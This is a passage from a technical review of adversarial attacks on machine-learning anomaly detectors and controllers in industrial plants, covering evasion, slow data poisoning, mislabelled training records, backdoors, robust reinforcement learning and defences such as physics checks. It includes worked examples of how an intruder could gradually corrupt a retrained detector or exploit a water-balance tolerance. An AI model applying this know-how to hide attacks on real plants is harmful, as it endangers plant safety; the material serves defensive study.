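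The researchers then let the attacker use a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and varies the most successful candidates, to search for pump and valve states that passed the rule checker while staying close to the original data. The attacker did not know the rules and learned only whether each candidate passed. The resulting data passed the checker, and the detector's accuracy was 39.56%. Recall was still 0.76, so this attack also worked mainly by causing false alarms. In a working plant, every failed candidate sent to the live checker would raise an alarm, so an intruder would need a copy of the checker to practise on. A rule checker requires few resources and is clearly worth having, but Jia and colleagues did not test how well it stops an attacker whose only aim is to stay hidden.

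### Training on altered attack data

Erba and colleagues argued that adversarial training does not apply to these detectors, because the detectors have no examples of attacks to learn from. Engineers who have recordings of attacks can train an additional classifier instead.

Jia and colleagues trained classifiers to tell original records from altered ones, using equal numbers of each. The classifiers were almost perfect when the test changes resembled those in training. However, a neural network trained on 10% changes to SWaT's sensors was only 50% accurate on 1% changes, no better than guessing. Training on the smallest changes generalised better. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, reached 99% accuracy on all four types of change after training on 1% changes to sensors. No attacker in these tests tried to fool both the anomaly detector and the new classifier.

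In *Adversarial Sample Generation for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems*, Mustafa, Khan and colleagues (2025) generated 112,480 adversarial samples from SWaT's attack recording by altering the inputs that most influence a neural network's output. They trained three classifiers based on decision trees on these samples and 410,400 normal records, then tested the classifiers on the unaltered attack recording. They report a best accuracy of 95% and describe the attacks in the test as previously unseen.

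Only 53,900 of the 449,919 test records belong to attacks, so a model that never raises an alarm is 88% accurate. The random forest that Mustafa and colleagues tested never raised one. Their best classifier caught 34,060 of the attack records, or 63%, with no false alarms, which gives an F1 of about 0.77. Principal component analysis had reached 0.88 in 2019 without any attack data, although the two studies prepared the data differently. The precision and recall that Mustafa and colleagues published look much higher because they were calculated for normal records.

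The classifiers did not train on the original attack records, but they did train on altered versions of data from the same recording. The attacks were therefore not really unseen, and the test cannot show how well the classifiers would recognise a new kind of attack. It also does not measure robustness, since the reported results are for ordinary attacks and not for inputs altered to fool these classifiers.

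Adversarial training has some support from a related field, the classification of network traffic. *Adversarial Example Attack Analysis of Low-Dimensional Industrial Control Network System Dataset* reports that, on data from a natural gas system, the technique made deep-learning models more resistant to attacks. Of the seven types of model compared, a recurrent network resisted black-box attacks best. These models learn from labelled attacks, so the result does not directly apply to detectors trained only on normal operation.

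### Recorded plants do not react

Almost all of these experiments used recorded data, which cannot show how the plant would respond to altered readings. This matters most when the false readings also reach the PLC, as they did in Kravchik and Shabtai's attack. They could not test how the altered readings would have affected the tank. They also note that the detector was not trained on data recorded during attacks, so its predictions during an attack may differ from how the plant would behave.

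A recording is a better substitute for a live plant when the false data go only to the detector, because the process then continues as it did in the original attack. The recording no longer applies if an operator sees the same false data and changes a setpoint, or notices that a pump sounds wrong. Using a recording also helps the attacker, who can see what happens next. Zizzo and colleagues optimised the false readings using later data from the recording, often starting 400 seconds before the attack began. A real intruder would need an accurate simulation of the plant to do the same.

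Erba and colleagues also ran their detector live on WADI. They trained it on 15 hours of normal operation, and over the next seven hours without an attack it gave two false alarms of ten minutes each. They then manipulated the plant's actuators in five ways, each for between 1 and 22 minutes. The detector detected four of the five manipulations, but the white-box and black-box methods each hid all four. The black-box method was fast enough for live use, since it needed about 5 milliseconds for each set of readings and the sensors reported every 10 seconds.

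The trial used real water and pumps, but the researchers simulated the data falsification, and their attacker could alter all 62 readings. They did not test whether an intruder who controlled only four sensors could have avoided detection during live operation.

The SWaT team also mostly made no effort to hide its recorded attacks. It wanted clear physical effects, so many of the attacks involve sudden jumps that a careful intruder would avoid. A gentler attack might be easier to conceal, but it might also do less harm or take so long that a shift change or routine inspection exposes it. Jia and colleagues did not investigate whether their altered data could lead to an attack that shuts the plant down. To find out, researchers would have to let the process run until the tank overflows, a pump runs dry or an independent safety switch stops it.

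## Poisoned training data

Poisoning changes what the model learns, unlike the attacks described so far, which leave the trained model unchanged. The damage lasts until someone retrains the model on clean data.

Suppose an intruder wants the tank's detector to accept a level reading that is far too low. The intruder could shift the gauge's readings slightly further from the truth each month, so that every retraining teaches the detector to tolerate a larger error. They could also get records of an attack into the archive labelled as normal operation, though this mislabelling can also happen by accident. Or they could plant a backdoor, which lets the detector work properly until a chosen pattern appears in its data, such as two quick movements of the drain valve, and then stops it from raising an alarm.

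### Slow poisoning of a detector that retrains

In *Can't Boil This Frog*, Kravchik and Shabtai (2020) tested whether small false readings could gradually corrupt an autoencoder that a plant retrains on recent data. As in their work on concealment, the attacker controls a sensor, so the PLC and the detector receive the same false value. The attacker also knows the model and its retraining schedule. Before retraining, the plant discards any data that raised an alarm, so the false readings must get past the detector they are meant to corrupt.

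If the tank's detector tolerates an error of 10 mm, the intruder can report a level 9 mm too low without raising an alarm. If retraining on such readings moves the predictions by 3 mm, the intruder can report a level 12 mm too low next time. After 30 rounds the predictions have moved by 90 mm, and a reading 100 mm too low passes. But the detector must not raise false alarms when the gauge reports the true level again, or staff will notice. The intruder therefore has to change the model's predictions in one situation without changing them in others. Clean records slow this down, and on artificial signals the number of poisoned sequences that Kravchik and Shabtai needed grew almost in proportion to the size of the training set.

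They tried two ways of choosing the false readings. One moves them step by step from normal values towards the planned attack, with smaller steps whenever an alarm sounds. The other uses gradients to calculate how a change in the training data would alter the retrained model's response to the attack.

Neither method could hide any of ten recorded SWaT attacks at full size, so the researchers scaled the attacks down. Four of the ten then succeeded, one without any poisoning because the smaller attack was already below the alarm threshold. Modelling two more related signals stopped three of the four, and halving the threshold stopped the fourth, even when the attack was only a quarter of the sensor's normal range. Kravchik and Shabtai concluded that attackers cannot easily manipulate detectors of this kind.

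A year later the result was very different. Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2021), in *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, applied the same two methods to seven of the ten attacks, all of which falsify a tank level:

| Readings the detector examines at once | Attacks hidden by stepwise method | Poisoning samples it needed | Attacks hidden by gradient method |
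|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 of 7 | 1 to 11 | 6 of 7 |
| 10 | 6 of 7 | 1 to 31 | 5 of 7 |
| 20 | 6 of 7 | 4 to 35 | 5 of 7 |
| 30 | 6 of 7 | 5 to 39 | 4 of 7 |

A poisoning sample here is a stretch of readings that covers the normal cycle of the process, so a single sample contains many records.

In 2020, a detector that modelled four signals from the first tank resisted two attacks on that tank's level gauge. In 2021, a detector modelled the same signals and examined two readings at once. After one or two poisoning samples, it failed to flag either attack, even though the attacks were now as large as the gauge's full normal range.

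A change in the data may explain this. The SWaT attack recording contains the false levels but not the true ones, so in 2021 the researchers used the recording of normal operation to re-create the attacks. Their attacker knew the true readings, as an intruder at the sensor would, and the other signals behaved as they had in training. The researchers also left out three attacks on other sensors. Two of these falsify a flow reading by more than 20 times its normal range and would probably have been the hardest to hide.

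The detectors' alarm thresholds were also higher than necessary. The threshold was 20% of a sensor's normal range for four of the attacks and 10% for the other three, but Kravchik and colleagues found that it could be as low as 5% without causing false alarms on SWaT. Lowering it from 20% to 10% made many of the poisoning attempts fail.

### Poisoning with less knowledge, and on a plant that reacts

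Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues (2022), in *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors*, extended the experiments to BATADAL and WADI, where poisoning also worked, and then tested an attacker with less knowledge. Using artificial signals, they prepared the poison on one detector and applied it to others trained with different optimisation algorithms. They report that 40% of the successful poisonings carried over to one algorithm and 28% to another. These rates look too low, because they are calculated from 32 successful poisonings, while the detailed results show only 16 for the original detector. Of those 16, 13 carried over to the first algorithm and 9 to the second, or 81% and 56%.

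A different type of network gave better protection. In 70 combinations of settings, poison prepared on an autoencoder never hid the attack from a convolutional network. The poison still lowered that network's residuals about as much as the autoencoder's, so a longer poisoning campaign might have worked.

The 2022 experiments also used the Tennessee Eastman simulation of a running plant. When the attacker falsified a flow reading, the controllers changed other signals in response, which could then raise alarms. The poisoning could also shut the plant down before the attacker was ready. Tests on recorded data do not reveal these problems. Kravchik and colleagues had to train two more models, one to predict how the other signals would respond and one to predict whether a manipulation would cause a shutdown. For one of the four planned attacks, the shutdown model used data from 19,537 simulated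 cases.

With this help, between 4 and 11 poisoning samples were enough for each attack. All four attacks ended in a safety shutdown, and the poisoning removed most of the warning before it:

| Attack | Alerts without poisoning | Alerts after poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 276 | 0 |
| 2 | 349 | 71 |
| 3 | 73 | 0 |
| 4 | 133 | 0 |

The 71 remaining alerts came just before the shutdown, too late to help an operator.

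An intruder can't rehearse thousands of manipulations on a working plant, so the attack requires a very accurate simulator. The safety limits also worked, and the damage was limited to lost production. But the 2020 finding that these detectors resist poisoning no longer holds when the attacker is well informed and the detector models three or four signals. Many plant detectors model dozens of signals, and the later experiments did not test whether modeling that many would still protect a detector the way adding two signals did in 2020.

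### Attack records labelled as normal

Mislabelling requires much less skill. Someone may forget to label an attack, set its start time wrongly or merge two exports without checking them. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, published in August 2026, measures the effect on eleven detectors that learn only from normal SWaT data. The researchers contaminated the training data in three ways:

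- They added attack records chosen at random.
- They added the attack records closest to the average normal record.
- They added random noise to some of the normal records.

They did each at 1%, 3%, 5% and 10% of the size of the clean training set, and repeated every combination three times with different random choices. The table gives each detector's F1 after clean training and its largest loss in any of the twelve conditions:

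| Detector | What it compares a new record with | Clean F1 | Largest loss | F1 left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence autoencoder | Its own reconstruction of 30 readings | 0.881 | 0.442 | 0.44 |
| Local outlier factor | The density around its 20 nearest neighbours | 0.876 | 0.660 | 0.22 |
| Angle-based | The directions of its 10 nearest neighbours | 0.874 | 0.674 | 0.20 |
| Autoencoder | Its own reconstruction of one record | 0.867 | 0.302 | 0.57 |
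| Nearest neighbour | The fifth-closest training record | 0.848 | 0.648 | 0.20 |
| One-class support vector machine | A boundary around the normal data | 0.814 | 0.068 | 0.75 |
| Principal component analysis | The main directions of variation | 0.813 | 0.045 | 0.77 |
| Histogram | How common each sensor's value is | 0.771 | 0.007 | 0.76 |
| Cluster-based | Eight clusters of normal records | 0.754 | 0.182 | 0.57 |
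| Isolation forest | Random splits of small samples | 0.733 | 0.000 | 0.73 |
| Robust covariance | The centre and spread of a trimmed sample | 0.726 | 0.126 | 0.60 |

About 12% of the test records belong to attacks, so a detector that flagged every record would score an F1 of 0.22. The three detectors that rely on nearby records scored no higher in their worst conditions.

With 1% random attack records in the training data, the smallest share tested, the local outlier factor's score fell from 0.876 to 0.398, the nearest-neighbour detector's from 0.848 to 0.335, the angle-based detector's from 0.874 to 0.305 and the sequence autoencoder's from 0.881 to 0.440. Most of the detectors learned from a pool of about 276,700 normal records, so 1% is about 2,770 records, or 46 minutes of data at one record a second. A plant that retrains on a month of data would reach 1% with a little over seven hours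 of mislabelled records.

### Why some detectors hardly changed

The nearest-neighbour detector measures the distance from a new record to the fifth-closest training record. Five attack records in the training data can therefore be enough to make a similar record look normal, however many clean records lie elsewhere. The local outlier factor and the angle-based detector also base their scores on a small neighbourhood.

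Principal component analysis uses every training record to find the directions in which the readings vary most, and treats whatever lies outside them as error. Suppose 1% of the records contain a level that is wrong by half the gauge's range. On a scale of 0 to 1 they add

0.01 × 0.99 × 0.5² ≈ 0.0025

to the variance of that level. A level that moves evenly between 500 and 800 mm on a 1,000 mm gauge already has a variance of 0.3² / 12 = 0.0075. The main directions hardly change, especially since different attacks shift different sensors. The isolation forest is even less sensitive, because it builds each of its 100 trees from only 256 records, and 1% contamination puts two or three attack records in each.

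This only protects against scattered contamination. If the attack records amount to 10% of the clean data and all shift the same level in the same way, they add about 0.02 to that level's variance and could create a new main direction of variance. According to *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, Rubinstein and colleagues showed in 2009 that poisoning can distort detectors based on principal component analysis. Even if average F1 drops only slightly, the detector may no longer catch one particular attack, which may be all an intruder needs.

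The choice of detector depends on how likely it is that a plant's archived data is contaminated. When trained on clean data, the local outlier factor missed 14% of attack records and principal component analysis missed 31%. Using the results for 1% random contamination, and assuming the largest loss for principal component analysis, the two have the same expected F1 when the chance of contamination is about one in seven. Principal component analysis is better if the chance is higher.

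### What the benchmark leaves open

For ten of the eleven detectors, the researchers assigned records to the training and test sets at random, so two readings taken a second apart in the same attack could end up in different sets. At 1% contamination, the random method adds about one in 14 of the attack records available for training, so many of the test records closely resemble records in the contaminated data. The benchmark therefore provides good evidence that a mislabelled attack in the training data can make a detector miss a repeat of that attack, but much less evidence about whether it can make the detector miss a new one.

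This may also explain why choosing the attack records closest to normal did less damage at low doses. Those records probably come from a few attacks and hide only those attacks. At a 10% dose, this rule selects nearly three quarters of the available attack records, and the three neighbourhood detectors also failed at that dose.

The sequence autoencoder kept its data in time order, so its score is not strictly comparable with the others. The score's fall to 0.440 is also hard to interpret. The researchers drew attack records at random, added them to the normal recording and then cut the result into windows of 30 readings. Unless they restored the original order, most of the contaminated windows combined readings from unrelated moments, which would not happen in a mislabelled archive. Some of the added records may also have come from the period used for testing.

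Random noise had little effect on any detector, but the test was mild. The noise affected at most one record in ten. Its standard deviation was 15% of that of each sensor's readings, or about 13 mm for the level that moves between 500 and 800 mm. Coordinated or lasting errors might do more harm.

All the results come from one dataset, and the researchers did not optimise the contamination against any detector. They also reset every alarm threshold on clean, labelled data that included attacks. A plant that sets its threshold from contaminated records, as in the tank example, would probably lose more detection performance. The researchers tuned some detectors much more thoroughly than others, so the exact ranking could change.

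### Backdoors

An attacker can create a backdoor by adding training records in which a trigger accompanies abnormal readings labelled as normal. Tests on ordinary data cannot reveal the backdoor, because the model makes no unusual errors until the trigger appears. The supplier of a finished model can also build a backdoor into its weights, and inspecting the plant's own records will not reveal it.

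The slow poisoning in the experiments by Kravchik and colleagues has an effect similar to that of a backdoor. The poisoned detector handles normal data properly but misses one prepared attack. A backdoor is more flexible, since the same trigger could hide many different attacks. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* cites a 2026 work by Jiang and colleagues on a backdoor attack against anomaly detectors in industrial control systems.

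In a plant, the intruder also has to produce the trigger at the right moment, which requires access to a sensor, a valve or the data stream. The trigger must be rare in normal operation, or the detector would miss alarms at random, which might reveal the backdoor. A second detector, trained by different people on separately collected data, is a reasonable precaution because it is unlikely to contain the same backdoor and could still raise the alarm. The voting certificates described earlier apply a similar idea.

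### Checking the records and the retrained model

Plants can start by recording where each batch of training data came from, who exported it and who labelled it. A cryptographic fingerprint calculated when the data enter the historian reveals any later edit. It can't reveal false readings from a manipulated gauge, because those were already false when the fingerprint was made. Unlabelled attack periods also go undetected unless someone compares the records with maintenance and incident logs.

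Screening data before retraining gives limited protection because the current detector, which may already be poisoned, does the screening. In all three Kravchik experiments, the plant rejected data that raised an alarm, but gradual poisoning still succeeded in the later two. An older model that nobody retrains is a better reference. In the tank example, no single round raises an alarm in the latest detector, but after 30 rounds the old model would show an error of about 100 mm. Ordinary wear also makes an old model less accurate, so an engineer would have to find out whether wear or poisoning caused the error.

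Some simple settings make poisoning harder. Kravchik and colleagues recommend a lower threshold and longer windows. Longer windows required more poisoning samples in most tests, and on SWaT, going from single readings to windows of 40 reduced the average F1 only from 0.846 to 0.824. They also ran two detectors in parallel on artificial signals, with windows of 2 and 22 readings, and let either raise an alarm. To hide an attack half as large as the signal's normal range, the attacker needed 8 samples against the 2-reading detector alone, 5 against the 22-reading detector alone and 62 against both. Needing more samples makes the attack slower and easier to notice, but does not prevent it.

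Every retrained model should also pass a test on protected data that nobody can change from the plant network. This test set should include recorded or simulated attacks as well as normal records, because a careful attacker makes sure that the poisoned detector raises no false alarms on normal data. Engineers should track the size of the residuals as well as the alarms, since the residual had already fallen substantially in the convolutional network that the poison failed to defeat. A plant can also set its alarm threshold on this data, which would have stopped the poisoned log in the tank example from widening the threshold to 40 mm. The set has to be renewed as the process changes, with the same care as in the original collection.

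Robust statistics limit how much a few extreme records can influence a model. If a plant sets its threshold at the largest residual in the training data, an attacker can raise it to any level with one false record. A threshold at the 99.5th percentile stays within the range of the genuine residuals as long as less than 0.5% of the data is false, about three and a half hours of a month's data. In the benchmark, however, the robust covariance detector, which sets aside outlying records when it calculates what is normal, lost 0.126, almost three times as much as ordinary principal component analysis. Setting aside outlying records works best when the false records look extreme, and many attack records probably do not.

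If a plant discovers poisoning, it needs to restore an earlier version of the model, along with the data, settings and software that produced it. Rollback works only if staff can tell when the poisoning began, so it depends on good records of the data's origin. The old model may also no longer fit the process. Kravchik and colleagues cite earlier work in which a detector trained on one recording from a test bed was useless on a later one because of drift between the two. The plant may therefore have to run on simple rules and closer supervision while it trains a clean replacement.

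### A physics check that does not learn

Poisoning the historian's records can't change a conservation law, so the law can help protect a model trained on those records. Mogollon-Gutierrez, Homaei and colleagues (2026), in *BALLAST*, used a tank's water balance for this purpose. Their system keeps changing the network addresses of a plant's devices to make them harder for an intruder to find, rather than detecting anomalies. A badly timed change could disrupt the controllers, so a trained model of the plant, called a digital twin, first predicts whether the process would stay within its safe limits.

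The twin learned from SWaT's historian data, and the plant in the experiments was a simulation based on SWaT. An attacker could poison up to 10% of the records used to retrain the twin, so that it would approve a harmful change. For each tank, the independent check calculates

r = |change in volume per hour − inflow + outflow|

and treats anything from 0.35 m³ an hour, about 14% of the normal inflow, as a violation. If the twin agrees with the sensors but the water balance is violated, someone has probably falsified the readings and the twin has learned to accept them. If the balance holds but the twin suddenly disagrees with the sensors, the twin itself is probably wrong.

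Poisoning succeeded in 78.5% of trials without the defence and 12.1% with it, where success meant that the twin approved a change that took the process outside its safe limits. Mogollon-Gutierrez and colleagues report running 100 trials for each type of attack, which cannot give fractions of a percent if each trial counts as a success or a failure, so it is unclear how they calculated the rates. If about 12 of 100 trials succeeded, the true rate could be between about 7% and 20%. The improvement is still far too large to be chance, but it was shown only for this twin and this type of attack, and the researchers did not test the check on a detector like those in the SWaT benchmark.

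The check is meant to catch crude falsification, such as random sensor values. Mogollon-Gutierrez and colleagues acknowledge that it would miss an attacker who alters the readings and the command records together so that the water balance still holds. Their threat model covers attacks over the network and excludes this attacker because the attack requires full access to both the historian and the control logic.

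A patient attacker may not need that access. On a tank with a cross-section of 2 m², the tolerance of 0.35 m³ an hour allows the reported level to drift from the true one by almost 175 mm an hour. The system also treats a gap between the twin and the sensors as a possible attack only if it opens within an hour. It attributes slower changes to wear, so it could mistake slow poisoning for an ageing pump. Mogollon-Gutierrez and colleagues suggest extending the system to compare the level gauge with a level calculated from the accumulated flow readings. This would expose the growing error unless the attacker has also falsified the flow meters.

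## Models that control the process: experiments in simulation

A learned controller operates the equipment, so a false reading can do damage without any further manipulation. A wrong output changes the process, which changes the readings the controller uses for its next decision. Researchers study this loop in simulators. The best-documented attacks on learned controllers were carried out in games and in simulations of robots and aircraft, while published tests on simulated chemical reactors tend to use random noise rather than deliberate attacks, or conventional controllers rather than learned ones.

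### How errors build up in a closed loop

Suppose that interference shifts a reactor's temperature by d in every step, and that the process and its controller together multiply any existing error by L. The error then follows

eₖ₊₁ = L × eₖ + d,

and after n steps it has grown from zero to d × (Lⁿ − 1) / (L − 1), or to n × d if L is exactly 1. With d = 0.1 °C a minute and L = 0.9, it never exceeds 1 °C. With L = 1 it reaches 5 °C after 50 minutes, and with L = 1.05 it reaches 21 °C. Values above 1 can occur in reactors whose reaction releases heat, because a higher temperature speeds up the reaction, which then releases heat faster.

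A good controller keeps L below 1 by correcting deviations, but it can correct only those its sensors report. If a thermometer reads 5 °C too low, the controller typically heats until the reading matches the setpoint, leaving the real temperature 5 °C too high. Model predictive control, which uses a model of the process to plan several steps ahead and replans after each step, has the same weakness. *Stochastic Tube-based Model Predictive Control for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) notes that such controllers rely heavily on current measurements, and calls the channel from sensor to controller a critical point of vulnerability.

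### What an attacker can alter

In reinforcement learning, a controller (the "agent") repeatedly observes a process, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, a survey of the field, describe the goal as finding a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that maximises the expected value of

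r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …,

where rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. For a heated reactor, the reward might be the value of the product minus the cost of energy, with a large penalty for overheating. Differences between the training simulator and the real plant can lead to unsafe decisions even without an attacker.

An attacker can interfere at several points:

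| Target | Example on a heated reactor |
|---|---|
| Observation | The thermometer reports 70 °C when the temperature is 80 °C |
| Action | The controller requests a heating valve opening of 40%, but the valve receives 60% |
| Process dynamics | Someone partly closes the cooling-water line, so the same valve opening removes less heat |
| Reward | Someone alters the quality measurements used in training, so the agent learns that overheating pays |

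Tampering with rewards is a form of poisoning, since a policy uses rewards only while it is learning. The other three attacks can happen at run time. A defence against one attack may not help against another. An agent trained to discount odd thermometer readings can still overheat the reactor if the valve does not move as commanded.

### Robust training as a game

One way to prepare an agent is to let it train against an adversary with a limited budget. Tan, Esfandiari and colleagues (2020), in *Robustifying Reinforcement Learning Agents via Action Space Adversarial Training*, wrote this for attacks on actions as

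max over θ of E[ min over δ in B of R(s, a + δ) ].

Here θ is the policy's weights, s is the state, a is the chosen action and δ is the adversary's change to that action. B is the set of changes within the adversary's budget, R is the reward, and E is the average over states and actions. The adversary picks the change that lowers the reward most, and training adjusts the weights to maximize the reward despite that change. Adversarial training of classifiers has the same structure, but a wrong action, unlike a classifier's single wrong answer, may cause trouble many steps later.

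The adversary can't calculate the inner minimum directly because it does not know the reward function. Tan and colleagues therefore used the policy's action probabilities as a substitute, since a trained policy gives high probability to actions with high expected reward. Their attack moves the action step by step towards less probable ones until it no longer changes, then scales the total change back to fit the budget.

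They tested the method in Lunar Lander, a simple game in which the agent fires engines to land a spacecraft. The agent sends two engine commands, each between −1 and 1, and the attacker had a budget of 1, enough to shift one command by half its range. In one version the budget limited the sum of the two changes, and in the other it limited their Euclidean length. Average scores were as follows:

| Training | Budget limits | Score without attack | Score under attack |
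|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Sum of changes | 2.21 | 0.74 |
| Robust | Sum of changes | 2.21 | 2.39 |
| Ordinary | Euclidean length | 2.21 | 0.60 |
| Robust | Euclidean length | 1.74 | 2.00 |

A score above 2.5 means the spacecraft landed and switched off its engines. A score between 1 and 2.5 means it landed but left them running, and a score below 1 means it crashed or flew out of the frame. Robust training prevented most of the loss that the attacks caused.

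Both robust agents did better under attack than without one. During training the adversary interfered at every step, so the agents probably came to depend on the interference. Attacks on a plant are rare, so its controller should perform best when there is no attack. The test also used the same attack method as the training. An attacker who searched directly for the lowest reward might do more harm.

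### Attacks that leave the task solvable

If an adversary is so strong that its false readings make a task impossible, every action earns the agent the same poor reward, so it cannot learn. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi et al., 2026) illustrates this with a narrow bridge. On open ground an agent can recover from almost any false observation, but on the bridge a single one may send it over the edge. Similarly, a reactor may have to cross a temperature range during start-up in which a small excess leads to a runaway reaction.

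Their method adjusts the strength of the attack to the situation. Let N be the best total reward the agent could still earn from its current position without an attack, and W the best it could earn under the worst attack. The adversary may use only attacks that leave at least

W + α × (N − W)

within reach. If N is 100, W is 20 and α is 0.6, an agent that responds perfectly must still be able to earn 68. To apply this, a neural network learns to predict the total reward for each position and attack strength. The adversary tries 40 strengths and finds the largest that meets the condition. It then draws the actual strength at random from a distribution based on that value, so the agent also meets weaker attacks and occasionally stronger ones.

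The parameter α determines how cautious the agent is. The agent switches to a safer action only if the gain in the worst case exceeds roughly α / (1 − α) times the loss in normal operation. At α = 0.6, it gives up one unit of normal reward only if it gains at least 1.5 units in the worst case, while at α = 0.3 about 0.43 units are enough. In a small grid puzzle, a standard robust method made the agent so cautious that it avoided the path to the goal, but with α = 0.3 it reached the goal. A similarly overcautious controller might keep a reactor too cool to make any product.

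The main experiments used HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged running robot, and the attacks altered only its observations. Schott and colleagues took a trained controller and trained it for another 30 million steps, with three runs for each setting. Controllers trained with α between 0.3 and 0.7 performed well over a wide range of attack strengths, and 0.6 gave the best results. Training at one fixed strength protected the robot mainly at that strength, as happened with fault-diagnosis networks trained at a single ε. Drawing the strength at random from the whole range helped, but α = 0.6 gave higher rewards both with and without an attack.

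The condition on α limits only the training adversary. A real intruder can attack at a moment when no controller could recover, and training cannot prepare an agent for that. The results also may not carry over to other systems. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) reports that adversarial training protected robot controllers only inconsistently, even though they had learned to respect safety constraints. Penalizing policies that react strongly to small changes in their observations was more useful.

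### Neural networks on simulated reactors

Process engineers have instead limited how sensitive a network can be to changes in its input. A network has a Lipschitz constant K if changing its input by some distance never changes its output by more than K times that distance. *Robust Machine Learning Modeling for Predictive Control Using Lipschitz-Constrained Neural Networks* (2023) built a limit on this constant into the model inside a predictive controller. The controller ran a heat-releasing reaction in a simulated reactor around an unstable operating point of 402 K (129 °C), where small deviations grow unless the controller corrects them.

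The networks learned from data with random noise added. The ordinary networks fitted the noise and had constants in the hundreds, while the limited networks had constants in single figures. In the control test, the ordinary network produced large, oscillating control actions and did not bring the reactor properly to its operating point. The limited network did almost as well as a controller that used the exact equations.

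The same property limits how far an attacker can shift the prediction with a false reading. An error of 0.01 in the scaled input can shift the prediction by as much as 1 if K is 100, but by only 0.01 if K is 1. However, nobody attacked the controller in this study, and a low K gives little protection against a large false reading.

Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen (2026), in *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, replaced the whole predictive controller with a small neural network. The predictive controller solves an optimisation problem at every step, which took 20.7 milliseconds on average. The network took 0.6 milliseconds, so it could run on much simpler hardware. The difficulty is proving that the network is as safe as the controller it imitates.

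The original controller treats the network's imitation error as a disturbance and is designed to tolerate it. In the simulated reactor, four concentrations must stay between 0.05 and 0.45 mol per litre, and the controller adjusts the concentration of one raw material in the feed. An imitation error of up to 0.05 in the feed concentration can shift the reactor's state by 0.0025 in a half-minute step. Random noise adds up to 0.001, so d is 0.0035, and L is 1.11. The formula for accumulated error then gives a deviation of up to 0.05 after nine steps. The controller therefore plans to stay at least 0.05 inside the limits at the ninth step, with smaller margins at earlier steps.

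The network learned from 6.4 million examples, spaced closely enough to limit the error between them. In 16,000 simulated steps from 100 starting points, it never violated a limit, and its largest error was 0.0009, below the permitted 0.05.

This leaves some room for false readings. The network's Lipschitz constant is at most 3.5, so a reading that is wrong by 0.014 mol per litre (3.5% of the permitted range) changes the feed command by no more than 0.049. Adding the largest observed error keeps the total within the 0.05 that the design tolerates. An intruder who can falsify a reading by no more than this amount should therefore not be able to push this reactor past its limits. This is an estimate from the published figures, since Alsmeier and colleagues tested only random noise. Their full guarantee also assumes that disturbances at different steps are independent, which an attacker's would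 not be.

The method does not scale to large plants such as Tennessee Eastman, which has 41 measurements, because the number of examples grows exponentially with the number of state variables. The process with four variables needed 6.4 million examples, so one with eight might need the square of that, or about 41 trillion.

### False readings and false records in conventional control

Conventional controllers are vulnerable to falsified sensor readings too. *Process Resilience under Optimal Data Injection Attacks* (2025) simulates two chemical reactors in series, with a standard linear controller and four state variables (a concentration and a temperature for each reactor). Its attack algorithm chooses which measurements to falsify by repeatedly adding the one that most improves the attack, until it reaches the permitted number. The order in which it picks them shows which sensors to protect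 first, as does the one-variable attack on fault-diagnosis models.

How a controller uses its sensors also affects how well it withstands falsified readings. *Plant Equivalent Controller Realizations for Attack-Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) rewrites a controller so that it behaves the same in normal operation but responds differently to a falsified reading. In a simulation of four connected tanks, with one level sensor falsified from 125 seconds onwards, the rewritten controller strongly reduced the effect on one of the two control signals but slightly increased it on the other. The method requires no machine learning, but a learned controller has no comparably simple equations to rewrite.

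When engineers design a controller from plant records, an attacker can also poison the records. *Data Poisoning Attacks Can Systematically Destabilize Data-Driven Control Synthesis* (2026) describes how to alter recorded states so that every controller that would stabilise the plant described by the altered records destabilises the real plant. The attacker does not need to know how the engineers will design the controller.

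Altered records can lead to a controller that destabilises the real plant. Suppose a reactor's temperature deviation x grows by 20% in each step and heating adds u, so the next deviation is 1.2x + u. A controller that sets u = Kx stabilises the process if 1.2 + K lies between −1 and 1, so K must be between −2.2 and −0.2. Now suppose an intruder alters the recorded temperatures so that heating appears to cool the reactor. The next deviation then appears to be 1.2x − u, and the values of K that appear to stabilise the process lie between 0.2 and 2.2. On the real plant, each of those values makes the deviation grow by at least 40% a step. Any engineer would spot this reversal, but errors in the relations among a dozen variables are much harder to notice. Testing the new controller on a simulator built from physical equations, without using the suspect records, could expose the problem before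 anyone connects the controller to the plant.

### Attacks on a chain of decisions

Many automated systems combine several models and use different ones in different operating states. *Data Manipulation Attacks Against Machine Learning Integrated Cyber-Physical Systems* (Choi, Alfeld and Ma, 2026) describes how to plan an attack on such a system. The attacker knows the system's states and the possible transitions between them, but an attempt to fool the models in a given state succeeds only with a certain probability. If the attempt fails, the system behaves as it normally would. The attacker wants to bring the system into a chosen state as soon as possible, and standard methods for planning under uncertainty can calculate the best move from every state.

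Their example is a self-driving car that the attacker wants to stop. If the car tends to brake for obstacles, the attacker only needs to make a minor obstacle appear in its camera images. If it tends to drive around them, the attacker must fake a blockage across several lanes. The best attack in one state therefore depends on the car's weaknesses in other states.

On a batch plant, an attacker who wants to cause a shutdown might have these chances:

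| Route from production to shutdown | First step succeeds | Second step succeeds | Both succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through holding | 50% | 10% | 5% |
| Through cleaning | 30% | 60% | 18% |

If the attacker gets one attempt at each step, the route through cleaning is more likely to succeed, although its first step is harder. If engineers add an independent check that makes the step from cleaning to shutdown succeed 10% of the time instead of 60%, the whole route succeeds only 3% of the time. The attacker's best chance is then 5%, through holding, so more work on the cleaning models would hardly help.

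These figures are invented for illustration. Choi and colleagues call their work preliminary and report no measured success rates on cars or industrial plants. They leave defence, including how to redesign the transitions, to future work.

### Shields

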